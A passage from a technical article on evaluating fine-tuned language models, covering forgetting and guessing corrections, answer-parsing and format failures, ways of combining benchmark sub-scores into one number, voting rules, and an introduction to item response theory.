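| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |

After instruction tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 23.4% of the items in a group labelled "knowledge" and gained 5.1%, while in mathematics it forgot 6.2% and gained 17.8%. Overall, gains exceeded losses by less than one point, so comparing averages would have suggested that the tuning did very little. Larger Qwen models generally forgot less, and total forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training methods cause less forgetting than earlier research had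 suggested, and most of their totals support this.

The subject groups need more caution because the researchers grouped subjects partly by similar patterns of forgetting, which makes the groups look more distinct than groups chosen in advance would. "Culture", where forgetting was often high, has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and a reading test, so the 23.4% is not a measure of forgotten facts.

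### Correcting for guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every lucky guess there should then be k − 1 unlucky ones, so the share of lucky guesses is the error rate divided by k − 1. They multiply that share by the error rate after training to predict how many items will flip from right to wrong by chance:

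chance flips = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

With four options and accuracies of 60% and 65%, this gives 0.40 × 0.35 / 3 = 0.047, or 4.7% of items. The prediction for flips from wrong to right is the same. If 12% of the items were lost and 17% gained, the corrected figures would be 7.3% forgotten and 12.3% gained. Any result below zero becomes zero. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, puts corrected forgetting at about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

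Forgetting is limited in the same way, because a model can only forget items it could answer without guessing. At 60% accuracy with four options, lucky guesses account for 13.3% of the items, which leaves 46.7% that the model could answer without guessing. Forgetting 7.3% of all items therefore means losing about a sixth of those.

The correction also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence against this. It compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random guesses would match a third of the time. For two Llama models, one built on the other, the figure was 97%. A fine-tuned model is also built on its base, so it will probably repeat many of the base model's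 guesses. A repeated guess cannot flip, so the correction may subtract too much.

The formula has another weakness that works in the opposite direction. It assumes that items the base model guessed are no more likely than others to be wrong after training, but a fine-tuned model will usually still lack most of the answers that its base lacked. In the worked example, the model guesses on 53.3% of items before training and 46.7% after. Suppose it learned some new answers and forgot none. If its guesses before and after training were independent, 46.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 8.8% of all items would go from right to wrong, nearly twice the formula's prediction. If half of the later guesses repeated the earlier choice, the figure would be 4.4%. The two errors may roughly cancel, but nobody can tell from the accuracies alone, so the results should also include the uncorrected flips.

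Random variation in the models' output is probably a bigger problem for the table above. Harmon and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the choice of words partly random. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of its scores on MMLU-Pro flipped each time. That is about 10% in each direction, close to the 10.8% and 11.4% in the table for the instruction-tuned version of that model. The tests differ, and the guessing correction removes some of these flips, but a good part of the measured forgetting in small models could be ordinary variation. This variation seems to matter much less for strong models. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that changed little in training, showed only 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains.

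### Correct answers that the scorer misses

Scoring software often finds a model's final answer with a pattern-matching rule, for example by taking the number after a fixed marker. If fine-tuning changes how a model presents its answers, the rule may miss correct ones. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on ARC-Challenge, one such rule could not extract 97.6% of the answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model but extracted all of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. On MMLU-Pro, it failed on 47.4% of answers from a small Llama model and 16.1% from a larger one. Comparing raw scores within either family would partly measure how well each model's answer style suited the rule.

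Some parsing faults affect only certain answers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for mathematics questions in several languages that always treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, 1.000 means one thousand, so the parser could read a correct answer of 1.000 as 1. A model that learned to write numbers in the German style would appear to have become worse at arithmetic.

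A scoring fault can exaggerate how much a model loses in fine-tuning. In *CRMA*, Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on five subjects in turn, using an added component meant to prevent forgetting. The automated GSM8K score fell from 79.7% to 57.3%, a loss of 22.4 points. But none of the fine-tuned model's 1,319 answers used the marker of four hash signs that standard scorers look for, and a simple fallback rule had often picked a number from the middle of the working. A corrected scorer found 917 right answers, or 69.5%, which reduced the loss to 10.2 points.

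More than half the apparent loss therefore came from scoring. The remaining loss is about six standard errors, so better parsing does not account for all of it. Its exact size is less certain. The researchers reviewed 220 answers by hand and found no false positives in a spot check of 20 corrections, but a check that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. They also kept the base model's original automated score. If the new scorer had found another 2% of correct answers from the base model, the loss would be 12.2 points. The researchers work for the company behind the method and have an interest in reporting a smaller loss, although they call the remaining drop non-trivial and list it as a limitation.

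The software that runs the model can also lower its score. Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model had apparently dropped from 57.2% to 17.7%. The drop was much smaller when they ran the model in different software, and they attribute the original result to a bug. Abro and Tahir report that a model's GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after medical training, and that result is an obvious candidate for both kinds of check.

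### Format failures in coding models

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) compares seven fine-tuned coding models with their base models. The models' developers had fine-tuned them to work as agents, which fix reported bugs over many steps by searching files and running commands. The researchers gave the models three simpler tasks from Django, a widely used software project, in which they had to write a missing method (a short block of code), finish a half-written one or repair a broken one. Each task had 359 items, so there are 7 × 3 × 359 = 7,539 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base.

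Success fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Of the new failures, 47.2% were format or parsing problems, such as code wrapped in tags that the test software could not read. The other 52.8% were more basic mistakes, including code that ran but failed its tests. The boundary is debatable, since the paper counts bad indentation as a format problem but other syntax errors as basic mistakes.

SWE-agent-LM-7B accounts for about 63% of the total decline, based on the paper's scores for each task, and OpenHands LM 32B accounts for another 24%. SWE-agent-LM-7B dropped from 52.9% to 5.9% on writing methods, from 51.0% to 2.2% on finishing them, and from 17.8% to 1.7% on repairs. The remaining five models lost an average of 1.6 points. The 47.2% therefore mostly describes two models that had trouble following the output instructions, and is not a good estimate of how often format explains a loss in a typical fine-tune.

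SWE-agent-LM-7B has a clear format problem. On the first task, 113 answers that were correct under the base model became unreadable, and 54 answers acquired indentation errors. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a larger model trained on the same kind of data, kept the required format, and its score rose from 64.1% to 66.6%. An evaluator who saw only the small model's score might conclude that agent training destroys a model's ability to write a Python method.

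### When the format failure is the loss

A format failure still matters if the user depends on the format. Suppose a hospital's software reads a dose from a fixed field, and the fine-tuned model now puts it in a sentence. The software can't use the answer even if the dose is correct, though a nurse reading it in a chat window could. Harmon and colleagues found that the Nemotron coding models often replied with a number when the instructions asked for the letter of an option. This is little evidence about their knowledge, but it is a real decline in following instructions.

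Shibaev and colleagues ran both models inside the agent software that SWE-agent-LM-7B was trained for, with a limit of ten steps. SWE-agent-LM-7B solved 24.5% of the method-writing items and its base solved none. Without that software, SWE-agent-LM-7B solved 5.9% and the base solved 52.9%. A developer who already uses the agent software would therefore benefit from the fine-tuned model, but one who sends plain requests would do much worse with it. The base model with plain requests scored highest of the four combinations on this task.

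The evaluator can report both a strict score, which requires the format users need, and a tolerant score, which accepts any clear answer. A large gap between them suggests a formatting problem that a new prompt, a better parser or a little more training on the output format might fix. If both scores fall, those fixes are less likely to be enough.

A tolerant score can still miss knowledge that the model has but cannot produce. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new ones. Recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly returned as training continued. The model never saw those facts again, so they must have survived in the weights. Removing a shift that the new training had applied to all the old facts together eliminated the collapse. They found a related effect in a pretrained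 language model, but the full collapse and recovery depend on how the new data overlap with the old, so this pattern may not be common.

Users can't get a fact from the model whether training erased it or only hid it. The difference matters to the developer, because research that Palit and colleagues cite shows that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can bring hidden abilities back. A wrong answer that the parser read correctly is therefore evidence that the model failed the item, but not that training erased the knowledge.

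### Working through the flips

The first step is to read the answers. The 90 arithmetic flips in the invented example are few enough to read in full, and for a larger test, a random sample of about 50 losses and 50 gains is usually enough to find a common fault. *GEMS* (2026) sorts failed GSM8K answers into three useful categories: correct answers that the parser missed, answers that ran out of space, and real calculation errors. It counts only the first as correct. Because it reviews only answers that the software marked wrong, its review can raise a score but never lower it. The same reader should also check a sample of answers marked right, ideally without knowing which model wrote them.

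If the sample contains readable answers that the software missed, the remedy is to write a more tolerant parser and rescore every answer from both models. If this recovers 25 of the 75 lost arithmetic items and changes nothing else, the loss shrinks from 12 points to 7, and McNemar's statistic falls from 40 to (50 − 15)² / 65 = 18.8. The loss is still far too large to be chance and exceeds a 5-point tolerance.

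A tolerant parser should be checked separately, because it may accept a number that the model did not give as its answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checks its parser by hand on 500 answers. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The paper attributes the unreadable answers to real faults in the models, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition, but leaves them out of the accuracy calculation. Unreadable answers should count as failures, because leaving them out can hide a loss in a before-and-after comparison. If a model gets 390 of 500 items right and 50 are unreadable, leaving those out raises its score from 78% to 86.7%.

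The next step is to measure how many items flip without any training by running the base model twice with the same settings. If 30 of the 500 arithmetic items flip, 15 in each direction, then the 15 gains in the original comparison could all be random, and so could about 15 of the losses. This estimate is rough because the fine-tuned model may be more or less consistent than its base. Running both models ten times on each item is better if the budget allows. An item that goes from nine successes to one is very probably a real loss, while a change from six to four could easily be chance.

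Repeat runs should cover the whole test, or at least both the gained and the lost items. Some items count as lost only because the fine-tuned model failed them by chance the first time, and it will pass many of those on a second attempt. Rerunning only the lost items would therefore make the damage look smaller than it is.

The final step is to group the remaining losses by topic, using labels chosen before anyone looked at the flips, and calculate the share of the base model's correct answers that the fine-tuned model lost in each group. Suppose 45 of the original 75 losses came from 100 questions on converting units, of which the base model had answered 90 correctly. The fine-tuned model then lost half of those correct answers, but only 30 of the 360 on other topics, or 8%. Differences in difficulty between the groups may explain part of this gap, and item response theory can help check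 that. But a developer whose medical model will calculate doses should test it on new unit-conversion questions before release, whatever its average across all arithmetic items.

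## Combining sub-scores into one number

Someone choosing among twenty saved versions of a fine-tuned model will probably want a single number for each. To produce one, the evaluator has to decide how much each ability counts relative to the others. Taking a plain average is also such a decision, although few people who report an average justify that choice.

### What an unweighted mean takes for granted

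Averaging sub-scores gives them all equal importance, treats a point on one test as equal to a point on any other, and lets good results on some tests make up for bad results on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions all three assumptions, especially the last.

If one of K sub-scores changes by d and the others stay the same, the mean changes by d/K. The 12-point arithmetic loss in the invented medical example lowers a mean of three sub-scores by 4 points, a mean of nine by 1.3 and a mean of 20 by 0.6. Adding tests also reduces the noise in the mean, but more slowly. If every change has a standard error of 2.3 points, the standard error of the mean change is 2.3/√K. The arithmetic loss is then 5.2 standard errors on its own, 1.7 in a mean of nine and 1.2 in a mean of 20. Although a broader set of tests is more likely to include the damaged ability, the damage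 is harder to detect in the average.

Equal weights also don't give sub-scores equal influence. General knowledge starts at 97% in the example, so a perfect score would raise the mean of three by only 1 point, while a perfect medical score would raise it by 12.7. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that averaging implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more headroom. When evaluators compare many models, the tests with the widest spread of scores affect the ranking most. A set of Atari games on which researchers score AI players relative to humans is an extreme case. The AI players score orders of magnitude higher than people in a few games, such as Atlantis, and those games dominate the mean. Researchers increasingly report the median instead.

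When two tests measure nearly the same thing, an average counts it twice. If the evaluator adds a second arithmetic test and it also falls by 12 points, the mean change goes from +0.3 to −2.8. Adding a second medical test that rises by 14 points instead would make it +3.8. Duplicates can be hard to spot from the names of the tests. Dehghani and colleagues found that two of the 19 image tasks in the VTAB benchmark use the same pictures, one for counting the objects and the other for judging how far away they are.

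### Averaging over items or over categories

The invented example has 500 items per test, so averaging the three scores gives the same result as pooling all 1,500 items. When the tests differ in size, the two methods can give very different results. If the medical test had 2,000 items and the percentages stayed the same, the average of the three scores would still rise by 0.3 points, but the share of all items answered correctly would rise from 72.5% to 79.7%. If the arithmetic test had the 2,000 items instead, that share would fall from 86.5% to 80.7%.

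Pooling the items makes sense if they are a random sample of what users ask, because common requests then count for more. Most test suites are not random samples. The size of each category usually depends on how many questions someone could find or write, and averaging over categories keeps those sizes from setting the weights. Rofin and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. In a group of three similar tasks, each gets a weight of 1/3, so the group counts as much as any other.

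### Three averages of the same changes

In the example, accuracy rose from 62% to 76% in medicine but fell from 97% to 96% in general knowledge and from 90% to 78% in arithmetic. The evaluator could average these changes in percentage points, as percentages of the starting scores, or in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

| Unit | Medicine | General knowledge | Arithmetic | Mean change |
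|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | +14 | −1 | −12 | +0.3 |
| Relative change | +22.6% | −1.0% | −13.3% | +2.7% |
| Log-odds | +0.66 | −0.30 | −0.93 | −0.19 |

The sign changes because each unit weights a point differently. In relative terms, a point of medical accuracy counts about one and a half times as much as a point of arithmetic, because medicine started lower. In log-odds, a point of arithmetic counts 1.6 times as much as a point of medicine, and the single point of general knowledge counts more than six times as much.

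None of these is neutral. In points, a fall from 97% to 96% counts the same as a fall from 62% to 61%, although the first increases errors by a third and the second by less than 3%. Relative changes give more weight to subjects in which the base model was weak. They also depend on whether the evaluator counts right or wrong answers. Errors fell by 37% in medicine but rose by 33% in general knowledge and 120% in arithmetic, an average increase of 39%. Log-odds give the most weight to scores near the ceiling, where a few items can produce a large change. Here, five extra errors in general knowledge account for more than half of the negative average.

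Chance could explain the rise in points. It could also explain the other two averages, which are each about 1.4 standard errors from zero if we treat the two runs as independent. The arithmetic loss is at least five standard errors in every unit.

### How an average diluted the loss of advice restraint

In Huang and colleagues' study of emotional-support conversations, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. One was "advice restraint", which means not rushing to offer solutions when the user wants to be heard. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the advice restraint score fell by 2.44 (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), but the mean of the nine scores fell by only 0.32.

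The mean fell by 0.32, so the nine scores fell by a total of 9 × 0.32 = 2.88. One quality accounted for 2.44 of that, leaving a net fall of 0.44 across the other eight, or about 0.05 each. Huang and colleagues note that gains elsewhere partly offset the loss, including 0.56 on recalling what the user had said earlier and 0.23 on giving specific rather than generic validation. But those two gains added only 0.09 to the mean. If the other eight scores had not changed, the fall of 2.44 would still have lowered the mean by only 0.27, so the loss is hard to see in the mean mostly because it is divided by nine.

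Across 26 changes from one model version to the next, the second-largest fall in advice restraint was 0.47. The researchers had not chosen advice restraint in advance, and the most extreme result in a large search tends to be exaggerated. However, a permutation test, which estimates how often chance would produce a result this extreme anywhere in the search, gave a p-value below 0.005.

A short instruction to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75, which was not significant. GPT-5 could therefore still hold back advice but did so less often by default. Developers can add the instruction, but this doesn't help users who talk to the model without it.

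Other judges confirmed the recovery but found it much smaller:

| Judge | Rise in GPT-5's score with the instruction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.46 | 2.71 to 4.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.67 | 1.23 to 2.10 |
| GLM-5 | 1.50 | 0.94 to 2.11 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude giving GPT-5's ordinary answers unusually low marks. If they are right, the original fall of 2.44 is probably also too large. Shrinking it in the same proportion would give about 1.1, which would lower the mean of the nine scores by only 0.12. In a check that relied less on judges, GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1, a difference in the same direction.

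The evidence that people would notice the change is weaker. On 64 real support conversations, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. People often disagree about such conversations too, with correlations of around 0.45 between their ratings, so human ratings may not be a reliable standard here. No human raters used the same criteria to compare GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The case is strong evidence that an average can dilute a large change in one judged quality, but not that users found GPT-5 less supportive.

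### Other ways to summarise the same scores

Several familiar summaries give very different impressions of the invented example:

| Summary | Base model | Fine-tuned model | What it preserves | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 83.0 | 83.3 | Size of every change in points | Which abilities changed |
| Geometric mean | 81.5 | 82.9 | Proportional changes | Equal value of a point at every level |
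| Harmonic mean | 79.9 | 82.4 | Proportional changes, with extra weight on low scores | Most of the influence of high scores |
| Median | 90 | 78 | The middle score | Everything above and below it |
| Minimum | 62 | 76 | The weakest score | All the others |
| Tests won | 2 | 1 | Direction of each change | Size of each change |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | Order of the models on each test | Size of each change |

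On the same scores, the minimum rises by 14 points and the median falls by 12. The minimum misses the loss in arithmetic because arithmetic is still not the lowest score. People sometimes recommend the minimum as a safeguard for weak areas, but it can miss a fall from a high score. To detect a fall, the evaluator would have to take the minimum of the changes, which is −12 here.

Dehghani and colleagues suggest the geometric mean as a remedy for the extra influence of tasks with headroom. In this example it increases that influence, because medicine has the most headroom and the geometric mean gives its gain more weight due to the low starting score. A clear advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying every score on one test by the same constant, as a change of units might, does not alter the ranking of the models. Its main weakness is that a single score of zero makes the result zero.

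The base model wins two of the three tests, but one of those wins is by a single point in general knowledge, which could easily be chance. Counting only changes clearly larger than the noise, as with the damaged, improved and unchanged benchmarks earlier, would give each model one win.

### Choosing the weights openly

An evaluator can also choose the weights and publish them. The Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of language models from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights for version 5.0.1:

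| Category (25% each) | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, produces an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To combine it with percentages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore becomes 5 points on a 0–100 scale. Because AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight, this adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as answering another 7.5% of the HLE-Diamond questions correctly. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same gain would have been equivalent to answering another 15% of those questions correctly. The divisor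 influences the index as much as the published weight does, but far fewer readers will notice it.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers) has a weight of 5%. A model could therefore gain one point for accuracy, lose two points for hallucinating more, and keep the same index score. Someone building a medical assistant might reasonably reject that trade.

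Some failures, however, remove all credit for a task in the index. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule it was supposed to respect, no matter how much of the work it completed. FrontierCode similarly gives zero to code that fails any essential check. Success on other tasks can still offset those zeros in the average.

The total also hides large differences between categories. In a snapshot that Raschka describes, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but twice the science score.

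Published weights also change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a saturated science test, GPQA Diamond, from its index and doubled the share of private test material to 40%. A developer who scored a base model before that update and compared it with a fine-tuned model scored afterward would mistake a change in the index for a change in the model.

The best weights depend on the use. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for different professions, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. For the hypothetical medical model, suppose general knowledge gets 10% and the other two abilities share the rest. The weighted mean then rises if medicine gets more than about 42%, and otherwise falls. Reporting this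 threshold is often more useful than defending one set of weights, because readers can decide whether their own weight for medicine would be above or below it.

### Discounting near-duplicates

If a test suite contains two nearly identical arithmetic tests, the evaluator can give each half the weight of a single test. The mean change in the example then returns from −2.8 to +0.3. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends this idea to tests that are only similar. The evaluator assigns a distance to every pair of tests, and a formula then divides weight among nearby tests. Every test keeps some weight, small changes to a test have small effects, and adding a near-copy changes only the weights of tests close to it.

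Even this modest aim requires a compromise. Suppose one test is unlike the others and gets half the weight, while three nearly identical tests share the other half. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a weight of 1/6. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, the pair counts almost as one test, so the weights approach 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, and this can happen however small the distances are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore cannot fully preserve each cluster's total weight and also guarantee that near-identical tests get near-identical weights, so they relax the requirement on cluster totals.

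Their method also lets the evaluator choose the distance. Treating tests as similar because models' scores on them are highly correlated risks missing losses, as the emotional-support study shows. When Huang and colleagues looked for redundant qualities, advice restraint had a correlation of 0.85 with emotional calibration (matching the user's emotional tone). They dropped emotional calibration because its scores varied less. If they had dropped advice restraint instead, they would have missed their main finding, because GPT-5's emotional calibration was about the same as GPT-4.1's. Even when two abilities are highly correlated across many models, the next model may change in only one of them. It is safer to reduce the weights of similar tests in the average than to remove any of them from the results.

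### Voting rules

Rofin and colleagues avoid the problem of units by treating each test as a voter that ranks the models. They draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, and compare eight rules:

| Rule | How it chooses a winner |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places |
| Borda | Most points, with equal steps between places |
| Dowdall | Most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on |
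| Threshold | Fewest last places, then fewest second-to-last places if there is a tie |
| Baldwin | Repeated Borda counts, dropping the lowest model each time |
| Condorcet | Beats every other model on more tests than it loses |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins minus defeats |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat, measured by the number of tests |

With only a base model and one fine-tuned version, all eight amount to counting which model wins more tests. They are more useful when a developer has several fine-tuned candidates. The threshold rule penalises last places, but a last place only means doing worse than the other candidates, so the rule is not a reliable way to avoid damaged models. If all the candidates had lost arithmetic ability, the rule would not reveal it.

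The choice of rule can change the winner. Rofin and colleagues applied five of these rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older language benchmarks. All five ranked the same system first as the mean did on GLUE, but three ranked a different system first on SuperGLUE. Some rules also barely separate the models. Plurality, for example, left 25 of GLUE's 30 systems tied.

The paper also reports low correlations between the full rankings, but at least one of them appears to be wrong. It gives a rank correlation of 0.24 between the mean and the Borda rule on SuperGLUE, but the two methods rank the top and bottom so similarly that the correlation must be at least about 0.4. The disagreements about first place are therefore better evidence than the correlations.

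Another disadvantage of rankings is that adding a third model to a comparison can reverse the order of the first two. When Rofin and colleagues added systems to GLUE one at a time, such reversals happened about eight times per run with the Borda rule and three times with Copeland. They never happened with the mean, because a model's mean depends only on its own scores.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

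Majority voting on each pair of models prevents such reversals, but it can produce a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this one in the formal logic questions of MMLU, with three measures as the voters:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

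Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one other on two of the three measures, so a majority vote across the measures gives no best model. Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects searched. When average ranks were used instead, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects.

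In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such problems for every possible set of votes. With three or more options, no rule can always give a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to the others, and avoid letting one voter decide everything. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real benchmarks do not produce every possible set of votes. They describe three patterns, any one of which is enough for majority voting to meet all of Arrow's conditions:

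- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models can be lined up, for example by size, so that each measure has one best point and gets steadily worse on either side.
- **Group-separable rankings:** in any selection of three or more models, some group is entirely above or entirely below the rest on every measure.
- **Near-consensus:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

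The first two patterns also require an odd number of measures. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held across all 57 subjects. Majority voting often worked even without these patterns. It gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of all individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

The average is high partly because four of the six measures were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the text of an answer. Majority voting was consistent every time with three accuracy measures, but only 80.8% of the time with accuracy, time and length. Voting is most likely to be consistent when the measures agree, which is also when an evaluator least needs a voting rule.

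When the full ranking is inconsistent, the researchers suggest looking for one model that beats all the others. If there is none, the evaluator can find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from that group based on the intended use. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a single model that beat the rest. For 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full set of models.

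This works better for choosing among many models, but a consistent ranking can still favour a damaged one. If a fine-tuned model gains one point on each of two tests and loses 40 on a third, it wins the majority vote against the original model.

### Evidence that the formula often matters little

Many of these alternatives may give much the same ranking in practice. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, introduced VTAB and used it to compare 18 ways of training image models. They tried seven alternatives to the plain mean, including the geometric mean, average rank and averages over groups of tasks. Each had a rank correlation above 0.87 with the mean, so at most about ten of the 153 pairs of methods changed order. They kept the plain mean because it was simple and the results were nearly the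 same.

This is good evidence that the formula matters little when models differ widely, and the methods here ranged from below 42% to 67.5%. It is less relevant to a base model and its fine-tuned version, whose averages may be less than a point apart. For example, in VTAB's results with more extensive tuning, a model trained on labelled images averaged 71.2%, and one that had also learned to recognise rotated images averaged 71.5%. The second model led because of a single task, counting objects, on which it scored 96.2% against 78.8%. The first model averaged 0.7 points higher on the other 18 tasks and won ten of the 19 tasks overall.

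The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the formula. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on VTAB and found that single-task rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the full ranking. On SuperGLUE, they ranked more than 55 models by their mean score on each of the 70 possible sets of four of the eight tasks, and six different models came first in at least one set.

### A mean for acceptable trades, limits for the rest

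A reasonable rule is to average only the abilities that users would be willing to trade for one another, and to set a separate limit on the drop in each ability that the developer chose to protect before training. In the medical example, a hospital might accept slightly worse general knowledge in return for better medical answers, but not worse arithmetic, because the model will calculate doses. The average would then cover only medicine and general knowledge, for a mean change of +6.5 points, and arithmetic would have its own limit of, say, a 5-point drop.

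Since every measured change is uncertain, the evaluator should compare the limit with the whole 95% interval:

- If the interval lies entirely within the limit, the model passes.
- If it lies entirely beyond the limit, the model fails.
- If it includes the limit, the test needs more items.

The item-by-item comparison gives an interval of 8.4 to 15.6 points for the arithmetic loss, so the model fails. For general knowledge, the interval runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.0. If the hospital also wanted to protect general knowledge, the model would pass on that score with a limit of 5 points, but with a limit of 2 the result would be undecided.

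A strict limit therefore needs a large enough test. With 200 items and two independent scores of 90%, the interval extends 5.9 points on either side of the measured change, so even a model that scores exactly the same as its base would fail a 5-point limit. With 500 items, the interval extends 3.7 points, and the same model would pass.

The mean is still useful alongside the limits. A model that lost 4 points on each of nine abilities could pass nine separate 5-point limits, but its mean would also fall by 4 points, which is easy to detect because averaging reduces noise. Small losses can also add up over successive rounds of training, so the evaluator should compare each new version with the original base model as well as the previous version.

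A firm limit will sometimes reject a model that users would have preferred. If a developer would accept a 6-point loss in arithmetic for a 30-point gain in medicine, they should include arithmetic in the mean instead, with a weight that reflects that trade. A developer with several candidates should discard those that exceed a limit, then choose the one with the highest mean. If none remain, the base model stays in use until further training produces one that passes.

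## Estimating ability with item response theory

Accuracy counts an item that nearly every model can answer the same as one that only the best models can. Item response theory (IRT), which came out of educational and psychological testing, estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same set of answers. For a fine-tuned model, IRT is most useful when the models being compared answered different items, or when a test is so easy that its percentages hardly change. But it can hide a loss that is confined to one kind of item.

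### From one parameter to four

The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in log-odds units. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 98% at four.

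Items also differ in how sharply they separate weaker models from stronger ones. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. The three-parameter model adds a lower limit, c, for lucky guesses, often about 0.25 when there are four options. The four-parameter model adds an upper limit, d, for items that even very able models sometimes miss, perhaps because the question is ambiguous:

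P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The table shows what each addition does to an item of difficulty 0.

| Model | Values | P at θ = −2 | P at θ = 0 | P at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | a = 1, c = 0, d = 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Two-parameter | a = 2, c = 0, d = 1 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Three-parameter | a = 2, c = 0.25, d = 1 | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| Four-parameter | a = 2, c = 0.25, d = 0.95 | 26% | 60% | 94% |

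In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted these versions to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On all eight, they rejected the assumption that every item has the same discrimination. Adding a guessing parameter improved one common measure of fit on only one benchmark, and adding an upper limit improved it on none. Most of these items are open-ended requests, where lucky guesses are rare, so the result may not hold for multiple-choice tests.

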